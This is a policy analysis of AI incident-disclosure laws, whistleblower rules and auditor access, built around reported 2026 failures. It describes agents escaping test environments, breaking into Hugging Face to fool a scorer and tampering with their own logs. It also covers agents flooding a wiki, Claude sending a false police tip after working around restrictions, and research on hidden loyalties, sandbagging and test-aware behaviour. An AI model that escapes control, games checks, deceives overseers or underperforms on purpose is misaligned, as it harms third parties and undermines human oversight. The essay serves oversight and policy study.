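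California's Office of Emergency Services must review each developer's report. It or the Attorney General may pass the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. SB 53 does not give the office power to inspect the developer's systems, demand further records or order a repair. New York's new office can adopt rules that require additional reporting, including about what happened after an incident, so it could eventually require much more than the basic form.

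The public will see very little of the incident reports, because all three states exempt them from their public-records laws. The authorities will instead publish annual summaries that combine the reports and remove names, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. These summaries could show that incidents are becoming more common. They would be less useful to a developer checking its own systems for a fault that another developer has reported, because the state is likely to leave out the details it would need.

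Members of the public can also submit incident reports, which the states may review but do not have to. Victims of a failure can therefore alert the authorities when the developer has not noticed it, but only if they suspect that a frontier model was responsible.

### Models used inside the company

Under SB 53, a large developer that assesses whether using its own models internally could lead to a catastrophe must send summaries of those assessments to the Office of Emergency Services. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. In New York and Illinois, the authority must agree to any schedule other than every three months. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made the assessments public, but legislators replaced this with confidential summaries.

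New York's office may share the summaries with other government bodies. The equivalent passage in SB 53 covers incident reports and employees' reports but does not mention summaries of internal use, so it is less clear that California's office can share them.

A regulator could learn from these summaries about a danger months before a model's release, or about a model that the company never releases. But a summary contains only what the company assessed and decided to include. The EU code requires developers to describe, in their report on each model, how they have used the model and expect to use it, including to build, oversee or test other models. As Charnock and colleagues point out, neither SB 53 nor the code specifies what information about internal use a developer should disclose.

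Their paper is meant to fill this gap. It concentrates on models that do "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data, running evaluations and maintaining the company's core infrastructure. A model sold to customers still counts if the company also uses it for such work. Narrower definitions, which cover only models unavailable outside the company, would leave out many of the systems that most influence a developer's next model.

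The paper suggests questions in four areas:

| Area | Examples of what a developer would disclose |
| --- | --- |
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research and coding; how internal models differ from public ones; the share of the company's internal computing for running models that goes to them |
| Usage | What tasks the models do; whether they typically run without human direction for seconds, hours or days; how much of the changes to the training process a human expert reviews |
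| Safety measures | What monitoring the company has; whether it has tried to make a model fool its monitors; how models score on tests for misalignment |
| Governance | Which uses the company forbids; who has access; how it responds to worrying behaviour; how it reviews its practices after an incident |

Some of these answers would help a regulator find failures. If a company's agents run for days and humans review few of their changes to the training process, a fault in one model could spread to its successor before anyone notices. A company that has never tried to make its models fool a monitor does not know how much the monitor misses. Capability scores help less, because they indicate how much damage a failure could do, not whether one has occurred.

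Disclosure also carries risks. Figures on computing could reveal a company's research plans or prompt competitors to speed up their own automation. Details of safeguards could help attackers or a misaligned model get around them. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies publish general summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators and trusted outsiders in confidence. Companies would update the benchmark scores with each major internal model or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Charnock and colleagues accept that confidentiality can't remove one deterrent to disclosure, the chance that a regulator will dislike what it reads.

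The proposal is sensible, but nobody has yet tested whether its list of questions helps find failures. It also has a gap that matters for the incidents of 2026. A model being tested for hacking ability is not doing a privileged task, so a developer could answer every question about its internal research agents without mentioning the environment in which it tests new models.

### Reports by employees

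If a company decides not to disclose a failure, an employee may be the only person who can reveal it. SB 53 protects employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to act. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated the law, but they don't have to prove that an incident has occurred.

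The company may not retaliate or use a contract to silence the employee. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. Officers and directors do not receive reports in which they are accused.

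This could also correct a bad classification. If managers decide that a serious event is not a critical safety incident, a safety researcher who disagrees can take the case directly to the Attorney General.

Late amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower protection, so it would not have covered the staff of an outside firm that runs a developer's test environment. It also may not cover a developer's own engineers if their jobs have nothing to do with safety, although California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report violations. Illinois has similar rules and adds its emergency management agency to the list of recipients. New York's final law omits whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. In the EU, the AI Act extends the general whistleblower directive to people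 who report violations of the Act.

No employee can report a failure that everyone in the company has missed, as everyone at Anthropic missed the break-in of January 2026.

### Checking disclosures without an audit

Of the three state laws, only Illinois's requires an independent audit, starting in 2028. Until then, the easiest check is to compare a company's published documents with one another. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, did this with OpenAI's documents.

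In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document that SB 53 requires. It covers cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the framework commits the company to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each category. In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not done so for any major release since. Those releases were a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September. Their system cards did not mention the tiers.

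OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It had tested GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, and had given Astra that policy's highest rating for cyber risk. The company called the older policy the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices align with legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) had given much the same description when it published the newer document in May, well before the allegation.

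This answer is fairly persuasive on cyber risk, where OpenAI published an assessment, although under a different name and scale. It does not address loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework does not assess, according to the Midas Project. Either OpenAI assigned tiers and appears to have left required results out of its transparency reports, or it assigned none and appears to have broken its own framework. The Midas Project could not tell which from public documents, and neither possibility would show that the models had failed. It found that an assessment was missing for a type of failure OpenAI had identified as a risk.

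The Midas Project's earlier allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex depended on the meaning of a single phrase in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. As Fortune (2026) reported in February, OpenAI said the group had misread the framework but acknowledged that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI read it as requiring extra safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and it believed this model lacked that ability. Outsiders could dispute the wording, but they would have needed OpenAI's test results or tests of their own to check the claim about the model.

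Both disputes give other developers a reason to write vaguer frameworks. OpenAI was open to the September allegation because it had promised specific tiers for specific categories. A company that had promised only to "consider" loss of control would have been much harder to catch in a violation.

A watchdog can publicise a possible violation of SB 53, but only the California Attorney General can sue for penalties under it. The office can also investigate AI companies under older laws. On 15 November 2026 it sued OpenAI over the cyberattack on Hugging Face and other incidents (California Attorney General, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws on the first page and accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how securely it tested its models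 and how closely it monitored them.

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. The state alleges that the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages it had sent to outsiders. These are one side's claims at the start of a lawsuit. If they are accurate, the state had obtained a count of the failures through its legal powers, but not the records it would need to find their causes.

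## How three failures of 2026 became public

Disclosure laws had little to do with how the public learned of three AI failures in 2026. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced a break-in before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. Outside researchers read a German wiki's edit history and discovered that other OpenAI agents had taken over the wiki. Anthropic published its own account of what Claude had done on real websites, including sending a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

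All three failures became public late, for different reasons. A developer may not detect a failure, may notice a problem but not attribute it to its own system, may recognise its system's behaviour but not consider it reportable, or may withhold the failure despite knowing that others would want to hear about it. A reporting duty can greatly reduce some of these delays but has almost no effect on others.

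### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two models could hack, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype it did not plan to release. Agents running on these models got out of the test environment, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's live service, downloaded four private code repositories and gained access to some internal data.

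OpenAI knew none of this at the time. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July a security tool flagged a different attack, by agents on OpenAI's own internal systems. Staff investigating the alert found Hugging Face login credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside account. On 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Its own investigation had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. Without the alert, OpenAI might have continued for some time to see itself only as a customer concerned about the break-in.

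OpenAI's staff had seen earlier signs of trouble. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using a message board that agents had improvised on an internal file service. The team also saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool detected agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test and to the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

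On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked the file service offline. The next day, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders shut the service down and changed some settings, and OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. The chain of events that ended at Hugging Face began on 8 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know that the message board existed or understand why it mattered. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded earlier to some of these signals.

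OpenAI took about a week to connect its agents to the break-in. The longer delay came before that, when people at the company saw related misbehaviour for about six weeks and misclassified it as a technical nuisance.

### Why SB 53 did not apply

Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to California officials, the hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report. OpenAI had clearly lost control of its agents, but under the law, loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. The damage also fell far short of the law's definition of a catastrophe.

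It is less obvious whether the incident fits the one category that doesn't require harm, deception of the developer. METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI had invited to study the agents' behaviour, told Fortune that the agents had run a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents had worked out how to produce answers to the test without solving the problems. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could get it to accept those answers as legitimate.

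A developer could reply that fooling an exam marker is not the same as subverting the developer's safety controls and does not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, though this reply is weakened by the fact that these agents broke into another company to do it. Still, the state did not read the law as covering the incident. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, regards the law's narrow coverage as a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier, broader bill, SB 1047.

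A broader law would have changed little after OpenAI recognised the agents as its own on 20 July, because the company went public within a day. But such a law could have made a difference earlier if it had required a report whenever agents took administrator control of a developer's own systems without permission. OpenAI's responders found that this had happened on 5 July. Under New York's 72-hour deadline, the report would have been due on 8 July, just as the agents were starting the actions that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. Under California's 15-day deadline, it would have been due on 20 July, a week after the break-in ended.

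Even the faster report would have prevented nothing unless someone at the agency had read it at once, understood it better than OpenAI's on-call staff had, and persuaded the company to keep its hacking tests switched off. Persuasion would have been necessary because SB 53 gives the agency no power to order that.

Outsiders can check what happened on Hugging Face's machines fairly well without relying on OpenAI, because Hugging Face had its own server records and, as Forlini notes, published a post-mortem on 29 July with code and evidence from its systems. The public must rely mostly on OpenAI's account of the warnings missed in May and June, because METR and Redwood examined the events of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's report also omits the prompt it gave the agents, which makes it hard to judge whether its instructions encouraged their behavior.

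### Thousands of posts on a German wiki

While those warnings were building up, other OpenAI agents were posting on DSEwiki, a public German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) dates the agents' first successful post to 24 May. They were working on timed tasks that involved looking things up on the web, and they used the wiki to share answers and links with one another. They wrote roughly 17,000 posts under more than 3,700 names.

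A moderator of the wiki was the first to notice the pages and began deleting them in June, and the agents set up backups. The moderator could see that something was flooding the site but could do little to find out who was running the agents.

Researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published their findings on 4 September. Their evidence for OpenAI's involvement varied in quality. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", but anybody can choose such a name. About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which has many customers. The best evidence was a set of visits from OpenAI's own network in San Francisco, which looked like a person browsing. The visits began on 21 June, and the editing stopped the next day.

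Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the researchers concluded OpenAI employees had probably found the agents and shut them down. If the researchers are right, someone at OpenAI knew about the wiki for 75 days before the public did. Nolan says the agents were active for roughly two months, but SiliconANGLE's dates give about four weeks.

OpenAI confirmed the episode the day after the researchers published, but did not say when it had learned of it. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* recounts an earlier Reuters report that OpenAI officials had found out weeks before and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face break-in. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to stay silent. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but this did not fully address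 the allegation about executives.

Anyone with access to the edit history could check how much the agents wrote, when they wrote it, and what they told one another, which is far more than outsiders can usually check. The history could not show which models were involved, what instructions they had, or what OpenAI's staff did after visiting the site.

### OpenAI's reason for its silence

OpenAI explained that it had classed the wiki as a research matter, not a security incident. It had long treated misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intended, as a research question to write up in publications such as system cards. The Hugging Face break-in had compromised two companies' security, so OpenAI handled it through the ordinary process for security incidents. OpenAI saw the wiki as another example of behaviour it had already described in research on its internal coding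 agents and in its safety notes for GPT-5.6.

A company that runs millions of agent tasks will see a lot of odd behaviour, and it can't issue a public notice about all of it. But a system card is no use to the moderator of a flooded website, who needs to know whose agents are responsible and how to make them stop. OpenAI said in September that it was still notifying outsiders whom its models had affected in less significant ways.

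After the Hugging Face break-in, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar asked OpenAI whether it knew of any similar cases. According to Ryan, the company refused to answer. An internal filing category might explain why OpenAI did not volunteer the wiki episode, but it does not explain why the company would refuse to answer a direct question. The evidence that OpenAI deliberately withheld the story is therefore fairly strong, though it rests on the accounts of Ryan and anonymous employees.

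### The gap in European law

No US law required OpenAI to report the wiki. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events, and called on lawmakers to expand them.

It is less clear whether OpenAI had to report the incident in Europe. OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice, including the safety chapter. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the code gives a developer five days from awareness to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and fifteen days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Thousands of posts on a nearly abandoned wiki fit neither description well. OpenAI had claimed that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web points out that OpenAI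 had already signed a reporting standard, but agrees that there is a gap in what such standards cover.

The AI Act requires developers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay but does not make clear how serious an incident must be. OpenAI seems to have read the phrase narrowly. On 18 September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that the company had notified the EU's AI Office of the Hugging Face break-in but not of the wiki.

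The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reports that a European Commission spokesman said on 7 September that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. The spokesman was probably referring to the report on Hugging Face. Nolan took him to mean a report about the wiki, but Euractiv's account is later and more specific.

OpenAI also sent no formal report about RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers alleged in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. A formal report would at least have given the regulator OpenAI's account.

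By October the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes doubt about whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing. The doubt is presumably greatest for models like the Hugging Face prototype, which OpenAI never meant to release.

The public would not have learned about the wiki even from a prompt report to the EU. Reports under the code go to the AI Office and national authorities, which do not have to pass them on to a website's owners.

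### The deadlines OpenAI set itself

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a set of voluntary rules, along with six new reports of misbehaviour. The company already had a procedure for the critical safety incidents that SB 53 covers. The new rules extend to behaviour that no US law requires it to disclose.

Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe how the process works. Any employee may flag a suspected case. Safety and alignment teams review it and put it on one of three tracks:

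| Track | When OpenAI will publish |
| --- | --- |
| Ready for disclosure | Within 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Within 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Later, with no fixed deadline |

OpenAI may issue a first notice before an investigation ends, but legal, security and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the details. An employee who thinks a case should be public can take it to senior leadership if colleagues disagree. OpenAI says the rules favour openness even when it is unsure how much an incident matters.

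The 6-business-day deadline is shorter than California's 15 days, and the 12-business-day deadline is slightly longer because it excludes weekends. Both cover far more kinds of behaviour than California's law. If they had applied to the wiki from Monday 22 June, when the editing stopped, OpenAI would have had to publish by 30 June on the fastest track, or by about 9 July after a minor investigation. Both dates fall before the break-in at Hugging Face. Other website owners could then have searched their own edit histories for similar activity, and OpenAI's incident-response leaders might have paid more attention to agents that left one another messages.

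The slowest track is a problem because it has no fixed deadline, and OpenAI expects to use it for complex cases that involve third parties. The Hugging Face and wiki incidents, which led to the framework, both involved third parties, so they might have fallen outside its fixed deadlines. OpenAI's own safety and alignment teams choose the track, and an employee they overrule can appeal only to the company's leaders, who reportedly wanted to keep the wiki incident quiet.

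The six reports suggest that OpenAI has lowered its threshold for disclosure. In one case, OpenAI found that an unreleased model had inserted instructions to ignore its developer into 27 of its own working summaries. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to hide mistakes and invent missing historical data. Another model searched public code for other people's access keys, then made up earnings figures when it could not find the real figures. In two cases, agents put files on public hosting services, once despite an instruction to use only local files.

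The reports also show how long some failures took to become public. Fried and Sabin date the earliest to October, eleven months before publication. OpenAI says it observed all six in the previous six months. If both are right, the October failure went unnoticed until at least mid-March.

### Claude's false tip to the police

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It reported that Claude, during both tests and internal use, had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

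In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip did no harm because it went to spam. In October, Fortune and The Business Times reported that the police had called the delay of about two months in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

Those two months include the time Anthropic took to find the tip and the time it then took to tell the police, so they do not show how long the company knew. If Anthropic found the tip in September and rang the police the next day, its monitoring was slow and its disclosure prompt, but if it found the tip in July, its monitoring was prompt and its disclosure slow. Anthropic was slow to notice its models' break-ins that year, which makes slow detection more likely.

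Even if all the state laws had been in force, none would have required a report, because nobody was hurt and Claude had deceived the police, not its developer. A message that went to spam would also be hard to classify as serious harm in the EU's sense. Most reporting laws don't cover near misses like this one, even though a false lead in a murder case could waste detectives' time or bring suspicion on an innocent person.

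The police could compare the tip with their own case files, but they had no obvious way to trace it to Claude. Someone who reads a strange message on a tip line will suspect a prank long before they suspect an AI company's test. Outsiders depend largely on Anthropic's account for how many websites were affected and what Claude was trying to do on them.

### Which delays a stricter duty could shorten

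The dates make it possible to separate the delays, at least roughly.

| Period | Length | Kind of delay | Could a stricter disclosure duty have shortened it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning signs at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in | About 6 weeks | Not classed as reportable | Yes, if it covered failures inside the developer's own systems |
| From the start of the break-in to Hugging Face's announcement | 5 days | Not detected by OpenAI | No |
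| From the announcement to OpenAI's recognition of its agents | 4 days | Not attributed | By a few days at most |
| From the first wiki post to the visits from OpenAI's network | 4 weeks | Not detected by OpenAI, as far as the evidence shows | No |
| From those visits to the researchers' publication | Up to 11 weeks | Not classed as reportable; reportedly known and withheld | Yes |
| From the false police tip to Anthropic's report to the police | About 2 months | Probably not detected for most of it | Probably not by much |

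A stricter disclosure duty would have helped most in the wiki case. OpenAI apparently had the facts by late June but no reason to publish them. A law requiring developers to report unauthorised activity on other people's websites would have given it one, whether the obstacle was how the incident was categorised or a decision to keep quiet.

A broader reporting duty would also have helped the employees who reportedly wanted to speak, because keeping quiet about the wiki would have been a violation they could report. They could not have counted on SB 53's whistleblower protection, since the wiki was hardly a catastrophic danger and keeping quiet about it broke no reporting duty in the state's law.

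The disclosure duty would have to include notifying the people affected. California keeps its incident reports confidential, so a report filed with the state would not have informed the wiki's moderator.

The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in are a harder case, because whether they must be reported depends on how the law defines a reportable event. On 27 June OpenAI's on-call staff reviewed agents' scanning of the network and decided that the test could go on. If the law had required them to report only "serious" incidents, they would probably have decided, for the same reasons, that this was not one. A plainer trigger, such as an agent gaining administrator rights that nobody gave it, leaves less room for that mistake but produces more reports about events that turn out not to matter.

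Attribution is mostly a matter of comparing two sets of records. Hugging Face's investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server, and OpenAI had the stolen credentials in its files. An agency that received reports from both companies could match such details. But OpenAI had nothing to send until its alert on 19 July, so a duty to report could have saved only a little time.

Monitoring would help much more than disclosure with failures that the developer has not detected. After the break-in, OpenAI ran the automated review system that it uses in its products on a set of the agents' transcripts, and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI had not been using the system on the tests where the failure happened, and a shorter reporting deadline would not have made it do so. A law could require such monitoring, or could hold developers to the diligent search that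 US product-safety rules presume.

### The cases that never became public

These three cases are a biased sample of AI failures, which affects almost any conclusion drawn from them. Each left traces outside the developer. Hugging Face had security staff and server logs. The wiki recorded every edit, and many of the agents had put OpenAI's name on their accounts. The police tip is known because Anthropic chose to publish it. An agent that corrupted a developer's own training data would leave nothing for a moderator or a victim to find.

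After the wiki report, volunteers looked for other traces of OpenAI's agents. Within days, Fortune (2026) reported that independent researchers had identified more websites where the agents had apparently posted messages or shared data, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described a search that was still turning up new ones. Because people find more incidents where they search, OpenAI looks worse than developers whose agents nobody has looked for. It may be worse, but a count of public incidents can't establish that.

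Far more failures probably remain private than have become public. California alleges more than 80 losses of control in its lawsuit against OpenAI, but the public has a detailed account of only a few of them.

The bias also makes the delays look shorter than they are. A delay can be measured only once someone finds the failure, and the delays for undiscovered failures are still growing. If Anthropic's staff had not come across the batch of transcripts recording the January break-in, the company's slowest known detection would have taken about three months instead of seven.

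## How much access an auditor needs to find a hidden failure

A failure that leaves no evidence outside the developer may still leave some inside, and the access an auditor needs depends on where that evidence is. Bias in a hiring model shows up in its answers, but a loyalty secretly trained into a model may be visible only in the training data, and an open internet connection on a test network only in logs.

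The argument that auditors need more than a model's answers goes back to Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They distinguished four kinds of access:

- **Black-box:** the auditor can send inputs to a system and see its outputs.
- **Grey-box:** the auditor can also see some internal information, such as the probability that a language model gives each possible next word.
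- **White-box:** the auditor can inspect everything inside the model, including its weights and its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input), and can train it further.
- **Outside-the-box:** the auditor can see material from around the model, such as training data, code, documents and the results of internal tests.

An auditor can have outside-the-box access together with any of the other three kinds. In early 2024, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading models had only black-box access and a few documents such as model cards.

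### Testing a public product without permission

Anyone with an account can test a released product. The tester sees what a customer sees, including the effects of the company's filters, and can find failures that a customer could trigger. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists many failures that outside researchers have found. Some researchers got past a model's safeguards by writing in languages with little training data, and others removed a model's safety training through the developer's own customisation service. Outsiders can also study what agents leave on the public internet, as the researchers who reconstructed the German wiki did. They cannot test an unreleased model or see what happened in a developer's own tests.

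Even limited safety testing carries legal risk, because testers have to try to elicit harmful output and companies' terms of service generally prohibit this. Longpre and colleagues report that companies have suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. They found that fear of suspension or a lawsuit delays some research, leads some people to share findings only with close contacts, and pushes others towards less sensitive problems. Their evidence comes from informal discussions among themselves and colleagues, so it shows that the deterrent exists but not how many failures went unreported because of it.

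They want companies to offer two protections. A legal safe harbour would be a promise not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows the company's published rules for reporting vulnerabilities. A technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts from suspension. Universities or non-profits could decide who qualifies, or the company could offer a transparent appeals process. Companies' own access programmes are weaker because the company chooses the researchers. OpenAI selects and commissions the members of its testing network, some of whom contribute as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

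More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for a safe harbour. Leading companies had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Almost a year later, few had kept the promise, according to FAS, a US science-policy organisation. Some paid for reports of security flaws, but few strongly encouraged safety research.

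US law protects security researchers better than it protects people who study a model's behaviour. In 2022 the Justice Department said it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law, but this does not necessarily cover all AI research. HackerOne, a company that runs programmes in which firms pay outsiders for finding bugs, introduced a voluntary framework in January 2026 to fill the gap. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorised research and to support researchers if somebody else does, but the framework does not protect researchers who test other companies' products.

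Copyright law is a further obstacle. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids getting around technical locks on protected material. AI researchers asked for an exemption, but the decision on 28 October 2024 did not grant one, according to HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that some common testing techniques may not break the law, which gives researchers a possible defence against legal threats. Other techniques may still be illegal.

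### Black-box access

An auditor invited by the developer can test a model before its release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes access that such an auditor may receive and a customer does not. It includes earlier versions of the model, a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, the model's raw chain of thought, and a way to switch off the filters. With this access, the auditor can tell whether the model is incapable of doing something dangerous or only refuses to.

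Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. This access provides evidence about the system itself, not just a document's description of it. It works with any internal design, and an auditor can easily repeat a query many times.

Casper and colleagues accept that queries are useful but argue that they can only reveal failures, not prove that there are none. A language model has far more possible inputs than anyone could try, so the result depends on which ones the auditor thinks of. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw.

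Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested black-box methods on a failure they had planted. They trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an openly available language model, to favour one politician. The model encouraged users with extreme views to act on them, even through political violence, when doing so would help this politician. In other conversations it behaved like an ordinary assistant. The loyalty stayed narrow because the training data included examples in which the model refused when the user's views did not fit or the politician was someone else. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of test conversations that met the conditions and in at most 2.5% of those that did not.

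Lamerton and Roger then tried to find the loyalty with five techniques, such as asking the model about it directly or writing the beginning of its answer. They made 30 attempts with each technique on each model at each level of prior knowledge.

| What the auditor knew | Attempts that revealed the loyalty |
| --- | --- |
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
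| The kind of user who sets off the behaviour | 0% |
| The politician's name | 0% to 17%, depending on the technique and model |

Petri, an automated agent that holds its own test conversations, did no better at the first three levels. When given both the politician and the trigger, it brought out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three models. But it also got answers that looked loyal in 70% of its conversations with an unmodified copy of the smallest model, so an auditor could have accused an innocent developer.

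Thirty attempts are few, and these models are much smaller than frontier models. An auditor with thousands of queries might do better, but would still face the main difficulty of guessing which politician to ask about.

Cen and Alur wrote in 2024 that black-box results faithfully reflect how a system behaves in practice, which was a reasonable assumption about models that could not tell a test from ordinary use. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere, so good test results alone are weak evidence of how that model behaves in use. Monitoring a model in use is also getting harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, judging by its pre-release testing, several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

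Some early evidence suggests that a model can behave differently when it is told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs on a task that tempted models to cheat. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line hardly affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The source is a forum post based on a few days' work and one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. If the effect is general, an auditor who tests a model openly will underestimate how often it cheats.

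### Partial access to a model's internals

With grey-box access, an auditor can see some of the numbers behind an answer. The most common are log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each word. These help with rare failures, such as a particular dangerous answer that a model gives once in 10,000 attempts. An auditor who asks the question 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing that answer, but can estimate its probability from the log-probabilities. The auditor still has to know which question and answer to check.

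Charnock and colleagues also put some fine-tuning (further training on examples the auditor chooses) at this grade, though Casper and colleagues class it as white-box. Developers usually try to train harmful abilities out of a model, but the abilities can remain dormant. If a small number of examples brings one back, the auditor learns that the model never lost it. This test matters most for models that customers can fine-tune or that thieves might steal.

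Grey-box access is much less useful for explaining a failure. The auditor may learn that a model is unexpectedly likely to give a harmful answer without learning why or which other inputs would produce it.

### White-box access

An auditor with white-box access can search for failures far more efficiently, because they can calculate how each small change to an input would affect the output and follow those changes towards a failure instead of guessing. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on closed models such as GPT-4 on open models, whose internals they could see, and then found that the attacks worked on the closed ones. White-box searches also produce inputs that look like gibberish, which a human tester would be very unlikely to try.

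The auditor can also alter the model's activations directly, which can bring out some failures more easily than searching for the right words. These failures include backdoors, which are behaviours that somebody has trained a model to show only in response to a trigger.

White-box access can even provide evidence that a failure is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only try many conversations and look for pandering, whereas white-box access lets the auditor check the model's activations for information about whether the user is conservative or liberal. If there is none, the model has no basis for that kind of pandering. The check is limited by the tools for reading activations, which are still imperfect.

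*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) illustrates the limits of interpretability tools. In this UK AISI experiment, one team had to identify which models another team had trained to underperform deliberately. The auditing team did not use sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into features that people can interpret, because training one for each model would have taken too long. Researchers later tried the method on two of the underperforming models and found features that offered weak evidence of deliberate errors, but the strength of one feature corresponded only loosely to how much a model was underperforming. Auditors in the game would also have had no honest version of the model for comparison. The researchers remained "largely divided" on whether the method would have helped.

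According to Charnock and colleagues, nobody outside the developers had tried white-box methods on a closed frontier model by January 2026. The evidence for these methods comes from open models, which researchers can usually study for as long as they like.

### Access, queries and computing power

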